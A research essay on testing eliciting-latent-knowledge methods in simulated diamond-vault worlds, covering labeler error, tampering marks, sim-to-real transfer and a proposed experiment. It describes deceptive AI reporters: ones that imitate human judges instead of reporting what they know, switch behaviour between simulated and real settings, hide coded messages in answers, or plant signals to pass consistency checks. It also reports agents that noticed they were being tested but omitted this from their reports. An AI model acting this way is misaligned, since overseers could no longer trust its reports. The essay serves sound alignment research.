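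The length of the translation is the easiest to adjust. In a gridworld that stores the diamond's position, the reporter only has to read one variable. In a world that stores a separate yes or no for every point, it has to add up the points inside the vault. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* calls this kind of translation linear, because each of one party's concepts is a weighted sum of the other's. A glider cannot be a weighted sum of cells, because the pattern exists only when the right cells are alive and the ones around them are dead. An experimenter can move through these levels while keeping the labeler and the question fixed, and watch for the point where reporters start to copy.

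Extra cameras can make copying harder, because the human simulator has to predict what people would conclude from all of them. Christiano suspected that this would give the direct translator only a modest, fixed advantage, since a reporter could find shortcuts that ignore most of the detail. Researchers could test this in a simulated world by adding one camera at a time and measuring how hard copying is after each addition.

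Simulated worlds also make some remedies easier to apply than they would be in reality. Christiano considered requiring similar situations to get similar answers. A small change in a real cat's position, or in the picture a hacked camera shows, should not change the answer. The human simulator violates this requirement because its answer changes from "cat" to "hacked" when a perfect fake picture gains a small visible flaw. Christiano could not turn the idea into a method, because nobody knows which changes to a predictor's internal state correspond to small changes in the world. In a simulated world, the experimenter can move the photograph by a centimetre and run the episode again. A method that relies on this ability might work in every simulated vault but be unusable in a real one.

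No setting removes the limit imposed by the answer key. Someone has to write *Y*, the program that computes the true answer from the log, so people must already know how to get from the simulator's variables to the answer. Any remaining difficulty has to come from the predictor, which may encode those variables in a strange way. The results with simulated orbits show that this happens even in a world with one short law. But the experimenter can only encourage strange encodings, and can't guarantee that the predictor's concepts will be as foreign as those of a system that has learned things about the real world that no person knows.

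It is also unclear how large a test must be. Christiano and colleagues suggest, as a caricature, that a method that fails on a tidy predictor with more than a billion parameters might keep working on a messy one until it reached a trillion, because most of the messy network's parameters would not belong to a single model of the world. If so, tidy simulated worlds could show the failure at sizes researchers can afford to train, long before it appeared in practical systems. An experimenter who finds no copying at any of these sizes would still not know whether the two costs cross at a larger one, and would do better to publish how the gap between them changes with size than the success alone.

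## Are simulated worlds too regular?

A simulated world can be large and still have little variety. An experimenter might generate a million vaults, but if one routine freezes the camera in all of them, every frozen feed will have the same flaw. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey of how simulated robots differ from real ones, lists repeatability as an advantage of simulation because it lets researchers compare algorithms under identical conditions. In a vault test, repeatability also lets a reporter learn patterns that hold in every simulated episode but not in reality. These patterns can make the reporter look more or less honest than it is.

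### Marks that give the tampering away

Suppose the simulated camera adds a little random noise to each pixel, as real cameras do. If the noise gives each of 4,096 pixels one of two shades with equal probability, the chance that two live frames of the same scene match exactly is 1 in 2^4096. But when a thief freezes the feed, the simulator repeats one frame, noise included. Exact repetition is therefore a reliable sign of a frozen feed, although a person watching would probably not notice the repetition.

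The reporter can learn this sign even if its labelled episodes contain no covert swaps. In some training episodes, a clumsy thief freezes the feed while a guard is in mid-stride. The labeler notices the frozen guard and answers that the diamond is gone. The rule "answer no if the frames repeat exactly" fits all of these labels. In the test, the thief freezes the feed when no guard is in view, which fools the labeler, but the reporter answers no every time and seems to have revealed what the predictor knows. The test therefore overstates the reporter's honesty, because a thief outside the simulator could use a fake feed with fresh noise, which the rule would miss.

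To expose the problem, the experimenter has to compare whole sequences, for instance by training a small classifier to separate tampered footage from honest footage. Single images are not enough, because every frozen frame was once a genuine frame. Adding the noise after the thief's trick instead of before it would remove this mark, but any marks that nobody has found would remain.

Testing on new episodes is not enough either. In an invented example, the training data contain clumsy versions of three tricks (a frozen feed, a photograph and a looped recording), and each leaves its own mark. The test has 100 covert episodes of each trick, plus 100 in which the thief leaves a glass replica.

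| Test episodes | Direct translator | Reporter that learned the marks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 with the three familiar tricks | 100% | 100% |
| 100 with the replica | 100% | 0% |
| All 400 | 100% | 75% |

Without the replica, the two reporters would have the same score however many new episodes the experimenter generated. The experimenter therefore has to hold out whole kinds of tampering, preferably each kind in turn, because any one of them might share a telltale mark with the others. The held-out kind should also use different code from the rest. If the same routine draws the photograph over the lens and the fake picture on the guard's monitor, both images may have the same telltale edge.

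*I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector of robot failures on mostly unfamiliar kinds of failure. The detector sees images of a robot arm at work, reads the instruction and judges whether the robot carried it out. It was trained only on cases where the robot did something other than what it was instructed to do. It was then tested on 400 failures in a second simulator, about 85% of which were of other kinds, such as dropping an object, and it flagged 89% of the 400. But the test set contained no successes, so a detector that called everything a failure would have scored 100%. A vault test on a held-out trick also needs to include honest episodes.

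### Errors that a reporter can predict

A reporter benefits from copying a labeler's mistakes only if it can predict them, and people's mistakes are less predictable than a script's. Suppose people miss 30% of covert swaps and nothing in the footage indicates which ones. Of 100 swaps in the training data, 70 are labeled "gone" and 30 are labeled "safe". A reporter that truthfully answers "gone" every time matches 70 labels, and one that always answers "safe" matches 30, so training favours the truthful reporter. If the labels came from a script that misses every swap, the truthful reporter would match none of them. Because a script's errors are so regular, using one as the labeler makes dishonesty look more likely than it would be with people who err in this way.

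Training for probabilities gives a less reassuring result. Let *p* be the reporter's stated probability that the diamond is gone. With the penalty measured in bits, as for the predictor's errors, the average over these swaps is

−0.7 log₂ *p* − 0.3 log₂(1 − *p*).

The expected loss is lowest at *p* = 0.7, where it equals 0.88 bits. A reporter that gave 99% would have an expected loss of 2.00 bits. Training therefore pushes the reporter towards 70% even when the predictor assigns the theft a probability of 100%. The owner would still get the right answer by choosing the more likely outcome, but might mistake the 70% for doubt about the diamond, when it is only the share of people who would notice the swap.

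An average miss rate of 30% can also hide errors that are quite predictable. Suppose three quarters of the swaps are easy to spot and people miss 10% of them, but they miss 90% of the rest. The average is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 90% = 30%. If the reporter can tell the easy swaps from the hard ones, its best answers change.

| Labeler and swaps | Swaps labelled "safe" | Best single answer | Best probability of "gone" |
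|---|---|---|---|
| Script, all swaps | 100% | Safe | 0% |
| People who err at random, all swaps | 30% | Gone | 70% |
| People who err unevenly, easy swaps | 10% | Gone | 90% |
| People who err unevenly, hard swaps | 90% | Safe | 10% |

When people make more mistakes on some footage than on other footage, the reporter that best fits their labels gets a quarter of the swaps wrong, even though people catch 70% of swaps overall. The reporter's accuracy depends on how much people's mistakes vary with the footage.

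### How predictable are people's mistakes?

Showing people the same thing twice is one way to find out. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, asked people to find a letter T among many Ls and showed them each display twice, mixed in with the others. Let *P*₁ and *P*₂ be the shares of targets missed on the first and second showing, and *P*₁₂ the share missed both times. If misses are random, *P*₁₂ = *P*₁ × *P*₂. If people miss the same targets again, *P*₁₂ equals the smaller of *P*₁ and *P*₂. In between, the share of targets that a person would miss every time is

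*d* = (*P*₁₂ − *P*₁*P*₂) / (1 − *P*₁ − *P*₂ + *P*₁₂).

In the uneven vault example, *P*₁ and *P*₂ are both 30%. Random errors would produce a *P*₁₂ of 9%, but the mix of easy and hard swaps produces 21%. The formula gives a *d* of 0.12 / 0.61, or about 20%, which is close to the 25% of swaps that are hard.

When the letters stood out clearly, the misses in the 2024 study were almost entirely random. On a noisy background with some faint letters, some misses were random and others repeatable, and people missed the faint letters more repeatably than the clear ones. *Errors in visual search* (Li, Wolfe and Hulleman, 2025), a follow-up with eye tracking, found that putting a yellow box around every letter reduced misses mainly for the faintest targets. Boxes around every object in the vault footage might similarly reduce the mistakes that a reporter could most easily copy.

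These experiments used still images, as did most of the older work on missed changes. *A Three-Feature Model to Predict Colour Change Blindness* (2019) aims to predict, from image features and limited information about the viewer, which colour changes people will overlook. It also notes that experience, age and culture affect what people miss. A reporter without information about who supplied a label cannot predict the part of the error that comes from these differences.

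For video, the closest evidence comes from studies of deepfakes, in which people judge whether a clip is genuine. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants missed 108 of 390 fakes, or 28%, close to the rate in the example. They were just as confident about the fakes as about the real videos, so keeping only confident labels would probably not remove many errors. Fakes are also getting harder to spot. In *DF26* (2026), people watching muted five-second clips recognised only 52.6% of its new fakes, compared with 70–75% in two older collections. Their accuracy on real clips was much the same in all three. If people miss nearly half of the fakes on average, even small differences between clips will make the most common label wrong for many fakes.

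People do even worse when they are not expecting anything. In *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, 66% of 171 people monitoring surveillance video failed to report an unexpected event. The failure rate was 55% for events relevant to their task and 79% for irrelevant ones, and experienced operators did no better than novices on the relevant events. A labeler told to look for swaps should catch more than this, but most people could miss a trick that nobody warned them about.

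Some clips seem harder than others. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026), which collected judgements of deepfakes from online workers, notes that performance varies substantially between videos. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) sorts fakes into easy and difficult ones by how often viewers recognised them. This sorting is weak evidence of predictability, because chance alone would put some clips below the average. If 20 people each judge a clip that fools 30% of viewers, the measured rate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

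Human errors are therefore probably partly predictable, falling between those of a script that always fails and those of one that fails at random. A script can imitate this if the experimenter gives each swap its own chance of fooling the labeler, depending for example on how faint the edge of the photograph is. The experimenter can then vary how much these chances differ while keeping the average at 30%. If reporters become dishonest only when the errors are highly predictable, the experimenter will know to measure how predictable people's errors are.

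### A model that recognises the simulation

A capable model may notice that the vault is simulated. Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, put language-model agents in charge of life support in a simulated lunar habitat. In early runs, agents inferred that they were in a simulation. Their clues included timestamps that counted from zero, placeholder crew names, and a clock that stood still between two readings.

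After Habdank corrected these details, the agents almost never mentioned a simulation in their written reports. Some models also returned a record of their reasoning. In those records, Grok 4.7 used a word such as "simulation" during its first six shifts in 54 of 72 episodes, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 1 of 33. Using such a word does not prove that a model thought the habitat was unreal, but the difference between reports and reasoning shows that a report that doesn't mention a simulation is poor evidence that the model was fooled. A reporter's yes-or-no answers provide even less information about whether it was fooled.

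A model's suspicion that it is being tested can bias a vault test in either direction. The model may infer that someone knows the correct answer and respond more truthfully than it would about a real vault. Or it may decide that there is no diamond, only a picture of one, and take the question to be about the picture. It would then answer yes after a covert swap, as a human simulator would, but this would not be a clear failure because the model had understood the question differently.

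The problem mostly concerns large pretrained models. A small network trained from scratch on one gridworld has no other data from which to learn that the world is artificial. For a pretrained model, an experimenter could look for a direction in the activations that separates simulated footage from real footage, shift the activations along it, and see whether the reporter's answers change. If they do, the score from the simulated vault poorly predicts how the model would answer elsewhere.

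### How much carries over to real footage?

Grislain and colleagues trained a detector of robot failures in one simulator, and it was 91% accurate on footage from that simulator. On real robot footage from one camera, it was 56% accurate. Guessing would have scored 50%, since half of the 276 real test cases were failures. The published figures imply that the detector labeled about 71% of the successful real episodes as failures. If it was also biased toward reporting failures in the second simulator, that would explain part of its 89% score there.

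Retraining only the detector's final layers on real footage raised its accuracy to 71%. Training them on real and simulated footage together gave 66%, so including the simulated examples at that stage made the detector less accurate.

A close visual match does not remove the gap between simulation and reality. In *TIMID*, Gallego, Salanova and colleagues (2026) built a photorealistic copy of their robot arena and used simulated video of it to train a detector for mistakes of timing, such as robots visiting two objects in the wrong order. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of mistakes caught, on a scale from 0 to 1. The detector scored 0.49 and 0.42 on two simulated tasks but 0.27 on real video without retraining. The last figure is imprecise because there were only eight real videos, but the four other methods tested all scored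 lower on them.

Results from inside a network are somewhat more encouraging. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a robot policy's internal states whether the robot would fail. A probe trained on simulated runs, with real runs used only to set the alarm threshold, did better than one that used real runs throughout. This matters for ELK because a reporter also reads internal states. However, the probes were not strong. On real runs of one policy, the best probe in the main comparison had an F1 of 0.58, while always predicting failure would have scored 0.73. On the other policy, the best probe scored 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 from always predicting failure.

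All three projects trained on correct labels, so none of these losses comes from copying a labeler. The detectors had learned things that were true only of simulated footage. A reporter with a perfect score on simulated swaps may have done the same.

### Adding variety

Procedural generation, in which a program assembles a new room, thief and theft for every episode, stops a reporter from memorising layouts. Randomised rendering varies the light, textures, camera noise and image compression, so a reporter cannot rely on exact pixels. Rajaprakash and colleagues added similar variety to the runs used for training and for setting thresholds, using distracting objects, changed scenes and reworded instructions. This raised the F1 score on real runs from 0.41 to 0.54 for one policy and from 0.75 to 0.81 for the other.

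Both methods vary only what the designer thought to vary. Varying the wallpaper doesn't help if the same routine always freezes the camera, so effort is probably better spent on varying the tampering than the decor. The random changes must also affect honest and tampered footage alike. If only the fake feed goes through image compression, compression becomes a new sign of tampering.

Human labelers make the errors more realistic but don't affect giveaways or recognition. They also cost too much to judge every episode. A reasonable compromise is to have several people judge a few hundred clips, then fit a script that misses the same kinds of swap at the same rates. The script can label the remaining episodes, and the experimenter can check it against new human answers.

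### Learned video world models

A more ambitious remedy is to replace the hand-written simulator with a learned video world model, a network trained on recordings to generate the next frames in response to actions. These models can produce far more varied and realistic scenes than a designer could build, but most lack the log that makes a vault test possible.

In *From Generation to Simulation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) audited 163 papers that built world models. Only 6 let a user query the state of a named object, or a physical property such as its mass, while the model was running. Forty-five produced depth maps or similar sensor data, but a network that generates a depth map along with the picture may make the same mistake in both.

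In an ordinary simulator, a stolen diamond has coordinates even when a photograph covers the camera lens. Besides lacking an interface for reading such facts, a model that generates only images may keep no lasting record of what is out of view. Wang and colleagues describe a user who opens a door, walks away and returns to find that the model no longer represents the door as open. In a vault generated this way, there may be no fact about where the diamond is until the camera shows the pedestal again, and so no true answer for the reporter to give.

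They also found little comparable evidence on whether these models produce the same episode twice from the same inputs and random seed. If they don't, an experimenter cannot rerun an episode with only one thing changed, such as whether the thief took the diamond.

Learned models also get the physics wrong in ways that matter for a vault. *WorldSimProbe* (Co, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested six openly available models on more than 18,000 cases of robots handling objects, using three physics simulators as the reference. The models' overall scores ranged from 36 to 64 out of 100. In one set of tests, the robot's commands never made it touch a particular object, so the object should have stayed still.

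| Why the model might imagine a contact | Object stayed still |
|---|---|
| The scene contains an extra, plausible-looking object | 75.0% |
| The object is close to the arm's path | 54.5% |
| The scene looks like a contact, but the commands rule it out | 38.6% |

The figures are averages over the models and simulators, and episodes in which the arm failed to move also counted as errors. The models often showed what usually happens in such a scene instead of what the commands would cause.

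The same tendency can hide failures. In a block-stacking task, Co and colleagues disturbed the robot's commands by increasing amounts. The task began to fail persistently at a disturbance of 0.05 in the physics simulator, but one learned model continued to show success up to 0.374 (about 7 times as much) and another up to 1.78 (about 36 times). A vault built on such a model could show the diamond as safe after a plan that would really have lost it, even if no one had tampered with the camera.

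Another AI would not reliably reconstruct the facts from the generated video. Co and colleagues used a vision-language model to check whether the robot had followed its commands in unfamiliar episodes. The model's output was yes in 91.7% of cases, while people answered yes in 42.2%.

A hybrid of a physics engine and a learned renderer looks more promising. OrbiSim, one of the six exceptions in the audit, computes positions, speeds and contact forces explicitly and draws the images in a separate step. An experimenter could compute the diamond's position with a physics engine and use a learned model only to make the images look real, which would keep the log exact. The experimenter would still have to check that the renderer never draws a diamond on an empty pedestal and does not leave a new mark on the tampered frames.

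## Can a reporter trained on simulator ground truth be trusted outside it?

In the tests described so far, the experimenter uses the log of true states only to grade the reporter's answers. The experimenter could also train the reporter on the log, using the true answer *Y*(*s*) as the label instead of the labeler's answer *L*(*o*). Covert swaps would then be labeled "gone" in the training data, and a human simulator would get every one of them wrong. A reporter trained this way is a state probe. Earlier, the state probe served only to set the ceiling for other methods' scores, but here the owner would use it as the reporter. However, a real vault has no log of true states, so nobody could train or grade the reporter there in the same way.

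### Better-informed sources of labels

Christiano and colleagues looked for a dataset that separates "correct" from "looks correct to a human". It would contain episodes that fool a human observer, with labels from a more accurate source. They considered several such sources and found a way each could fail.

One source of labels is the person who plans the trick. A reporter can match this person's labels by checking for every trick a person might think of, but it would still miss tricks that no person would think of.

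If AI assistants teach the planner more about the world, the reporter can imitate the better-taught planner. The planner could even adopt whatever model of the world predicts the footage best. But that model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, and the planner could then label only the footage.

Entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest for ELK proposals suggested training on a series of judges, each more careful than the last, and extrapolating to the truth. The center replied that the reporter might learn to imitate a judge who is better than any in the training data but still fallible. Marking each label with the judge's place in the series would discourage this. But the owner would then have to ask for the answers of a judge who never supplied a label, and the reporter might behave badly when asked, as the arithmetic model of Harris and colleagues did in three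 of its nine runs.

### When the source is a log

A log of the simulator's state seems to end this series, because it stays correct whatever happens to the simulated cameras. Christiano and colleagues compare the general problem to receiving the code that runs our universe and having to work out which parts of it correspond to the things we know. A simulator's developer already knows which variables represent the diamond.

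But a reporter can imitate a program just as it can imitate a person. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem also covers an evaluator that observes the truth during training and has to infer it afterwards. Suppose the program *Y* checks only whether the diamond's horizontal coordinates fall within the pedestal's outline. If a thief lifts the diamond straight up through the ceiling, *Y* returns "safe", and the reporter learns to say the same.

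If *Y* has no such faults, "report the truth" and "report what *Y* would return" agree on every episode that the simulator can produce. In a real room, *Y* has nothing to read, and reporters with identical training scores may answer differently. Suppose a real thief leaves a hologram of the diamond, and the simulator contains no holograms:

- A direct translator finds in the predictor's state that the diamond is gone, and says so.
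- Another reporter works out which simulated episode would best explain its inputs. Every candidate contains a real diamond, so it answers "safe".
- If the training data also included real footage with people's labels, a third reporter may translate on simulated footage and imitate people on real footage. It also answers "safe".

The Alignment Research Center described this kind of switching in response to another contest proposal, which was to train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors. The hope was that each honest reporter would need only a small change to suit the next predictor. But a predictor can acquire a fundamentally new way of predicting, and the reporter may find it easier to copy people's answers in those cases than to learn a second translation. It would then translate or copy depending on how the predictor represents the situation. A predictor trained on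 both gridworlds and real rooms might well represent them differently.

The center also considered training directly in simulation, but thought this would require a wide range of extremely realistic simulations, which nobody could build at the time. A predictor trained only on less realistic simulations would do worse in the real world than its competitors, and training on both simulated and real footage would leave the transfer problem unsolved. Progress in AI might improve learned simulators, but people would then have to elicit those simulators' latent knowledge.

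### Making paired worlds

*Paired worlds* are two simulated episodes with the same rendered observations but different true states. For example, the same photograph covers the lens in both episodes, but the diamond is still behind it in only one. A labeler who sees only the images must give the same answer for both, while a direct translator should give different answers.

*ELK Thought Dump*, an online essay, connects such comparisons with the philosopher Robert Nozick's definition of knowledge. Under this definition, a person who believes something true knows it only if they would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. A pair tests whether the reporter's answers meet both conditions.

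The essay's preferred way to state the conditions is as conditional probabilities, which it illustrates with dominoes. A predictor that sees the first domino fall knows that the last one will fall. If somebody held up the last domino, the predictor would still expect it to fall, but this hardly shows that it lacked the knowledge before. Similarly, an experimenter should not simply delete the diamond from the simulator's memory, because a theft or other covert swap is useful only if it leaves a trace in the predictor's inputs, such as a motor command that unlocks the diamond's case.

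The easiest way to make a pair is to save the simulator's complete state just after the photograph goes up, then run the episode twice from there, once with the command that unlocks the case and once without it. The camera noise should have its own random number generator, because simulating the theft may otherwise draw numbers from the shared generator and change the noise. The experimenter compares the two videos pixel by pixel and discards the pair if they differ.

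A more general approach starts from some footage and samples hidden states that could have produced it. *Selecting Belief-State Approximations in Simulators with Latent States* (Jiang, 2025) studies this problem for simulators with hidden variables. The simplest method runs the simulator repeatedly and keeps the runs that match the footage, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the length of the episode. If each new frame has a one in four chance of matching, about one run in a million matches for ten frames and one in a trillion for twenty.

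Faster methods only approximate the right distribution, so Jiang proposes a way to choose among them. For each recorded history, a classifier learns to tell two methods' samples apart. The experimenter then applies it to the hidden state that really occurred, and prefers the method whose samples it classifies as most similar to the real states. Comparing the observations that follow, instead of the hidden states, is also possible but would be a poor choice for paired worlds, because a method that always puts the diamond on its pedestal produces flawless footage while the photograph stays up.

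A pair of simulated worlds can test different things depending on what the experimenter holds fixed. If the worlds match in both images and motor commands, an honest reporter can only give a probability. For example, if the diamond is missing in 300 of 1,000 correctly sampled states that share those images and commands, a well-informed reporter should put the chance of theft at 30%. If a reporter can tell such worlds apart, information is leaking to it.

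Jiang warns that a policy trained by reloading saved states may come to depend on hidden information. Suppose a thief is hiding behind the left door, and the vault's planner tests ten plans from the same saved state. It finds that bolting the left door works, although no sensor showed the thief. A predictor trained on these episodes could learn that a bolted left door means a thief was behind it. To prevent this, the experimenter can draw a new hidden state for each test, consistent with what the vault had observed.

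### Rewarding answers that vary

A human simulator gives the same answer for both worlds in a pair, so several contest entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. The reward could depend on how hard the answers are to predict or how much they change when the predictor's state changes.

The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state to pick at random among the worlds a person would consider possible. The table applies this counterexample to pairs of worlds that differ only in the diamond, with a photograph covering the lens in both.

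| Reporter | Pairs with different answers | Correct answers | Pairs with both answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Human simulator | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Tampering detector | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Random, if people think theft has a 50% chance | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Random, if people think theft has a 10% chance | 18% | 50% | 9% |

The random reporters, which pick among the worlds people believe possible, earn more of the reward for variation than the human simulator, although their answers are no more accurate. The direct translator earns the most, but the center is concerned with cases where copying people is much simpler and faster than translating. In those cases, picking at random would also be simpler and faster than translating.

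The center illustrated the proposal with a different pair of worlds, one where the camera works and one where a thief has hacked it. A tampering detector would answer correctly in both of these worlds, so a test should include both kinds of pair.

With a simulator's log, the experimenter can reward correct answers instead of varied ones. A reporter that guesses at random gets half of its answers wrong on the pairs in the table, so training moves it away from guessing. On real footage, the experimenter can reward variation but cannot check the answers. A reporter could therefore translate in simulated vaults, guess in real ones, and earn a good reward in both.

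Many entrants proposed rewarding the reporter more when its answers help a second AI with another task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. Simply answering at random might help very little, but a reporter could hide information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Leaving out irrelevant questions does not solve this, because the footage may not settle even a relevant question, such as whether anyone has tampered with the camera. The reporter could then use its yes or no to that question as part of a code. In a simulated vault, the log would show which of these answers were false.

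### Letting the reporter change the predictor's state

Abram Demski won a prize in the contest for a proposal that tests the reporter on hypothetical cases. One round works as follows:

1. The reporter answers questions about an episode in which the diamond is safe.
2. A person picks a different answer to one of them, such as "the diamond is gone".
3. A search finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give that answer.
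4. The predictor recomputes everything that depends on the changed part.
5. The reporter answers other questions from the new state, without being told what changed, and the person judges whether the answers fit together.

If the change does not alter the predicted footage, a simple human simulator would answer that the diamond is safe. The person would know this was wrong because they had asked for a world in which the diamond was gone.

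This depends on being able to make a small, precise change to the facts a predictor stores. The Alignment Research Center objects that a predictor may not store each fact in a fixed place. It might, for instance, store a list of claims whose order depends on what it detected first. Changing one fact without affecting others could then be very hard.

A reporter can also cheat by reserving a small part of the predictor's state as a signal. It normally imitates a person watching the footage, but if the signal has been altered, it reads the alteration as an instruction, such as "pretend the diamond is gone", and imitates a person who believes that. Writing the instruction takes a smaller change than removing the diamond from the predictor's model of the world, so the search selects the instruction, and the reporter's later answers are perfectly consistent. *ELK Thought Dump* describes much the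 same trick and notes that such a reporter would look suspicious because it always reads the same place. The essay leaves open whether this could repair the proposal.

A simulator also allows a check using paired worlds. The experimenter applies the reporter's change to the predictor's state in the safe world, then compares the resulting forecast with what happens in the world where the thief took the diamond. If the photograph later falls, the forecast should show an empty pedestal. A coded message would change the reporter's answers but probably not this forecast. The experimenter can also replace the predictor's state with the one recorded in the paired world, so the reporter has no chance to write a message.

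### Three uses that assume different amounts of transfer

Rejecting a method is the use of a simulator that requires the fewest assumptions. If a method produces a human simulator in a small simulated vault, even though the predictor has registered every swap, its developers have to explain why a real vault would be easier. One such failure is enough to reject the method for someone who wants a guarantee, but for someone who wants a method that usually works, the failure counts only if its cause also exists in reality. The cause might not exist there if, for example, the simulator's labeler was a three-line script that any network could copy.

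A simulator can be used to rank methods even if their scores don't carry over to reality, as long as their order does. Suppose two methods score 90% and 70% in simulation but 60% and 50% in reality. Both simulated scores are much too high, but the better method still ranks first. The order could reverse if the leading method relied on something that only a simulator offers, such as rerunning an episode with one object moved. A ranking is therefore more credible if it holds across several simulated worlds that differ from one another.

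Christiano and colleagues wanted experiments of this sort, including ones that train reporters with weaker data and evaluate them against overseers held out from training. Because they were unsure how far the results would extrapolate, they also suggested training many different reporters and treating a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering. A reporter trained on a simulator's log could be added to such a group at little risk, because if it wrongly answered "safe" in a real vault, the others could still report tampering.

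A simulator can be useful even if a reporter trained in it can't be trusted outside it. In robotics, *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* shows that when a policy trained in simulation fails in the real world, simulation can still teach a robot to explore efficiently there. Similarly, experimenters could use a simulated vault to identify the kinds of theft that best separate honest reporters from copies, then stage those thefts in a real room.

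Deploying the trained reporter on its own requires the strongest assumption, that each of its answers will remain true in a world it was not trained on. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020), in *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, warn that mismatches between simulation and reality can cause mistakes that are dangerous and difficult for an agent to discover. A reporter's mistakes would be especially hard to notice, because the footage would look normal even when its answers were wrong.

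Deployment also changes which plans the reporter has to judge. *ELK Thought Dump* cautions that answers that correlate highly with the truth in training may not do so once the whole system is running. If a reporter wrongly approves one plan in 1,000 and the vault considers 10,000 plans, it will approve about ten bad ones. If tampering produces the best-looking footage, the vault will choose one of those ten.

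### An experiment on transfer

Nobody can log the true state of the real world, but an experimenter can use a second simulator in its place. The reporter may train on the state log from the first simulator, the *practice world*, but the log from the second, the *target world*, is used only for scoring. The two worlds should have different simulation and rendering code. A single predictor trains on unlabelled footage from both worlds, including footage of every kind of tampering.

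Three things vary:

- **Labeler skill.** The labeler in the target world sees one, three or five cameras.
- **Mismatch of concepts.** Objects in the practice world fill one cell each. In the target world they fill one cell, many cells in a regular pattern, or many cells in an irregular pattern. The experimenter measures the mismatch by training a probe for the guard's position in one world and testing it in the other.
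- **Kind of tampering.** The thief uses a photograph, a frozen feed, a glass replica, or a trick that exploits a physical law unknown to the labeler. The experimenter leaves each kind in turn out of the labelled episodes in the practice world.

This gives 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 conditions. In each, the experimenter trains six reporters.

| Reporter | Labels in the practice world | Labels in the target world |
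|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Log, without the left-out tampering | Labeler, easy cases |
| Baseline | Labeler, easy cases | Labeler, easy cases |
| Shuffled control | As for the candidate, but shuffled wherever the labeler is wrong | Labeler, easy cases |
| Planted human simulator | Labeler, all cases | Labeler, all cases |
| Planted switcher | Log, all cases | Labeler, all cases |
| Ceiling | Log, all cases | Log, all cases |

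The planted human simulator is the positive control. It trains on the labeler's mistakes as well as the correct labels, so its training rewards copying the labeler. If it does not copy those mistakes, the network was unable to learn them, and finding no copying in the candidate means little. The planted switcher is rewarded for translating in the practice world and copying in the target world. Friedl and colleagues call for models with deliberately hidden knowledge to test elicitation methods, and these two reporters would serve a similar purpose.

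The shuffled control follows Harris and colleagues, who shuffled their descriptions of the evaluator to check that the extra text alone did not help. If the reporter trained on shuffled labels does as well as the candidate, the candidate's advantage did not come from true labels.

Each reporter should train from nine random starting points. If a method works in two thirds of runs, as theirs did, three runs would all succeed 30% of the time, and its unreliability would go unnoticed. With nine runs, that would happen only 2.6% of the time. The design needs up to 1,944 reporters, but these can be small, and it needs only 27 predictors.

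The main score is the fraction of the gap between floor and ceiling that the candidate closes in the target world on the left-out kind of tampering. The floor is the planted human simulator's score. Only episodes where the labeler is wrong count, with equal numbers of stolen and safe diamonds.

| Result in the target world | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The candidate recovers most of the gap in every condition, and far more than the baseline | Training on the log transfers |
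| Its answers to the same episodes stay the same when a more or less skilled labeler supplies the easy labels | It is translating, not copying |
| It recovers little of the gap, and its mistakes match the labeler's | It has become a human simulator outside the practice world |
| It recovers little of the gap, but its mistakes do not match the labeler's | It has failed to generalise for some other reason |
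| Its score falls steadily as the mismatch grows | Transfer will probably fail for a predictor with stranger concepts |

The experimenter uses the planted switcher to test the checks. Its answers in the practice world are excellent, so nobody could detect the problem there. Without opening the target world's log, the experimenter applies every check that would be possible in a real vault, such as comparing several reporters or having the reporter change the predictor's state. If the switcher passes a check, then passing that check is little reason to trust a reporter in a real vault.

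A candidate reporter that does well in simulation could then be tested in a real room, where the person who stages each theft knows where the diamond is. If it catches all of 300 staged swaps, its miss rate on swaps of that kind is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. The trial would give much less evidence about tricks that no person could stage.
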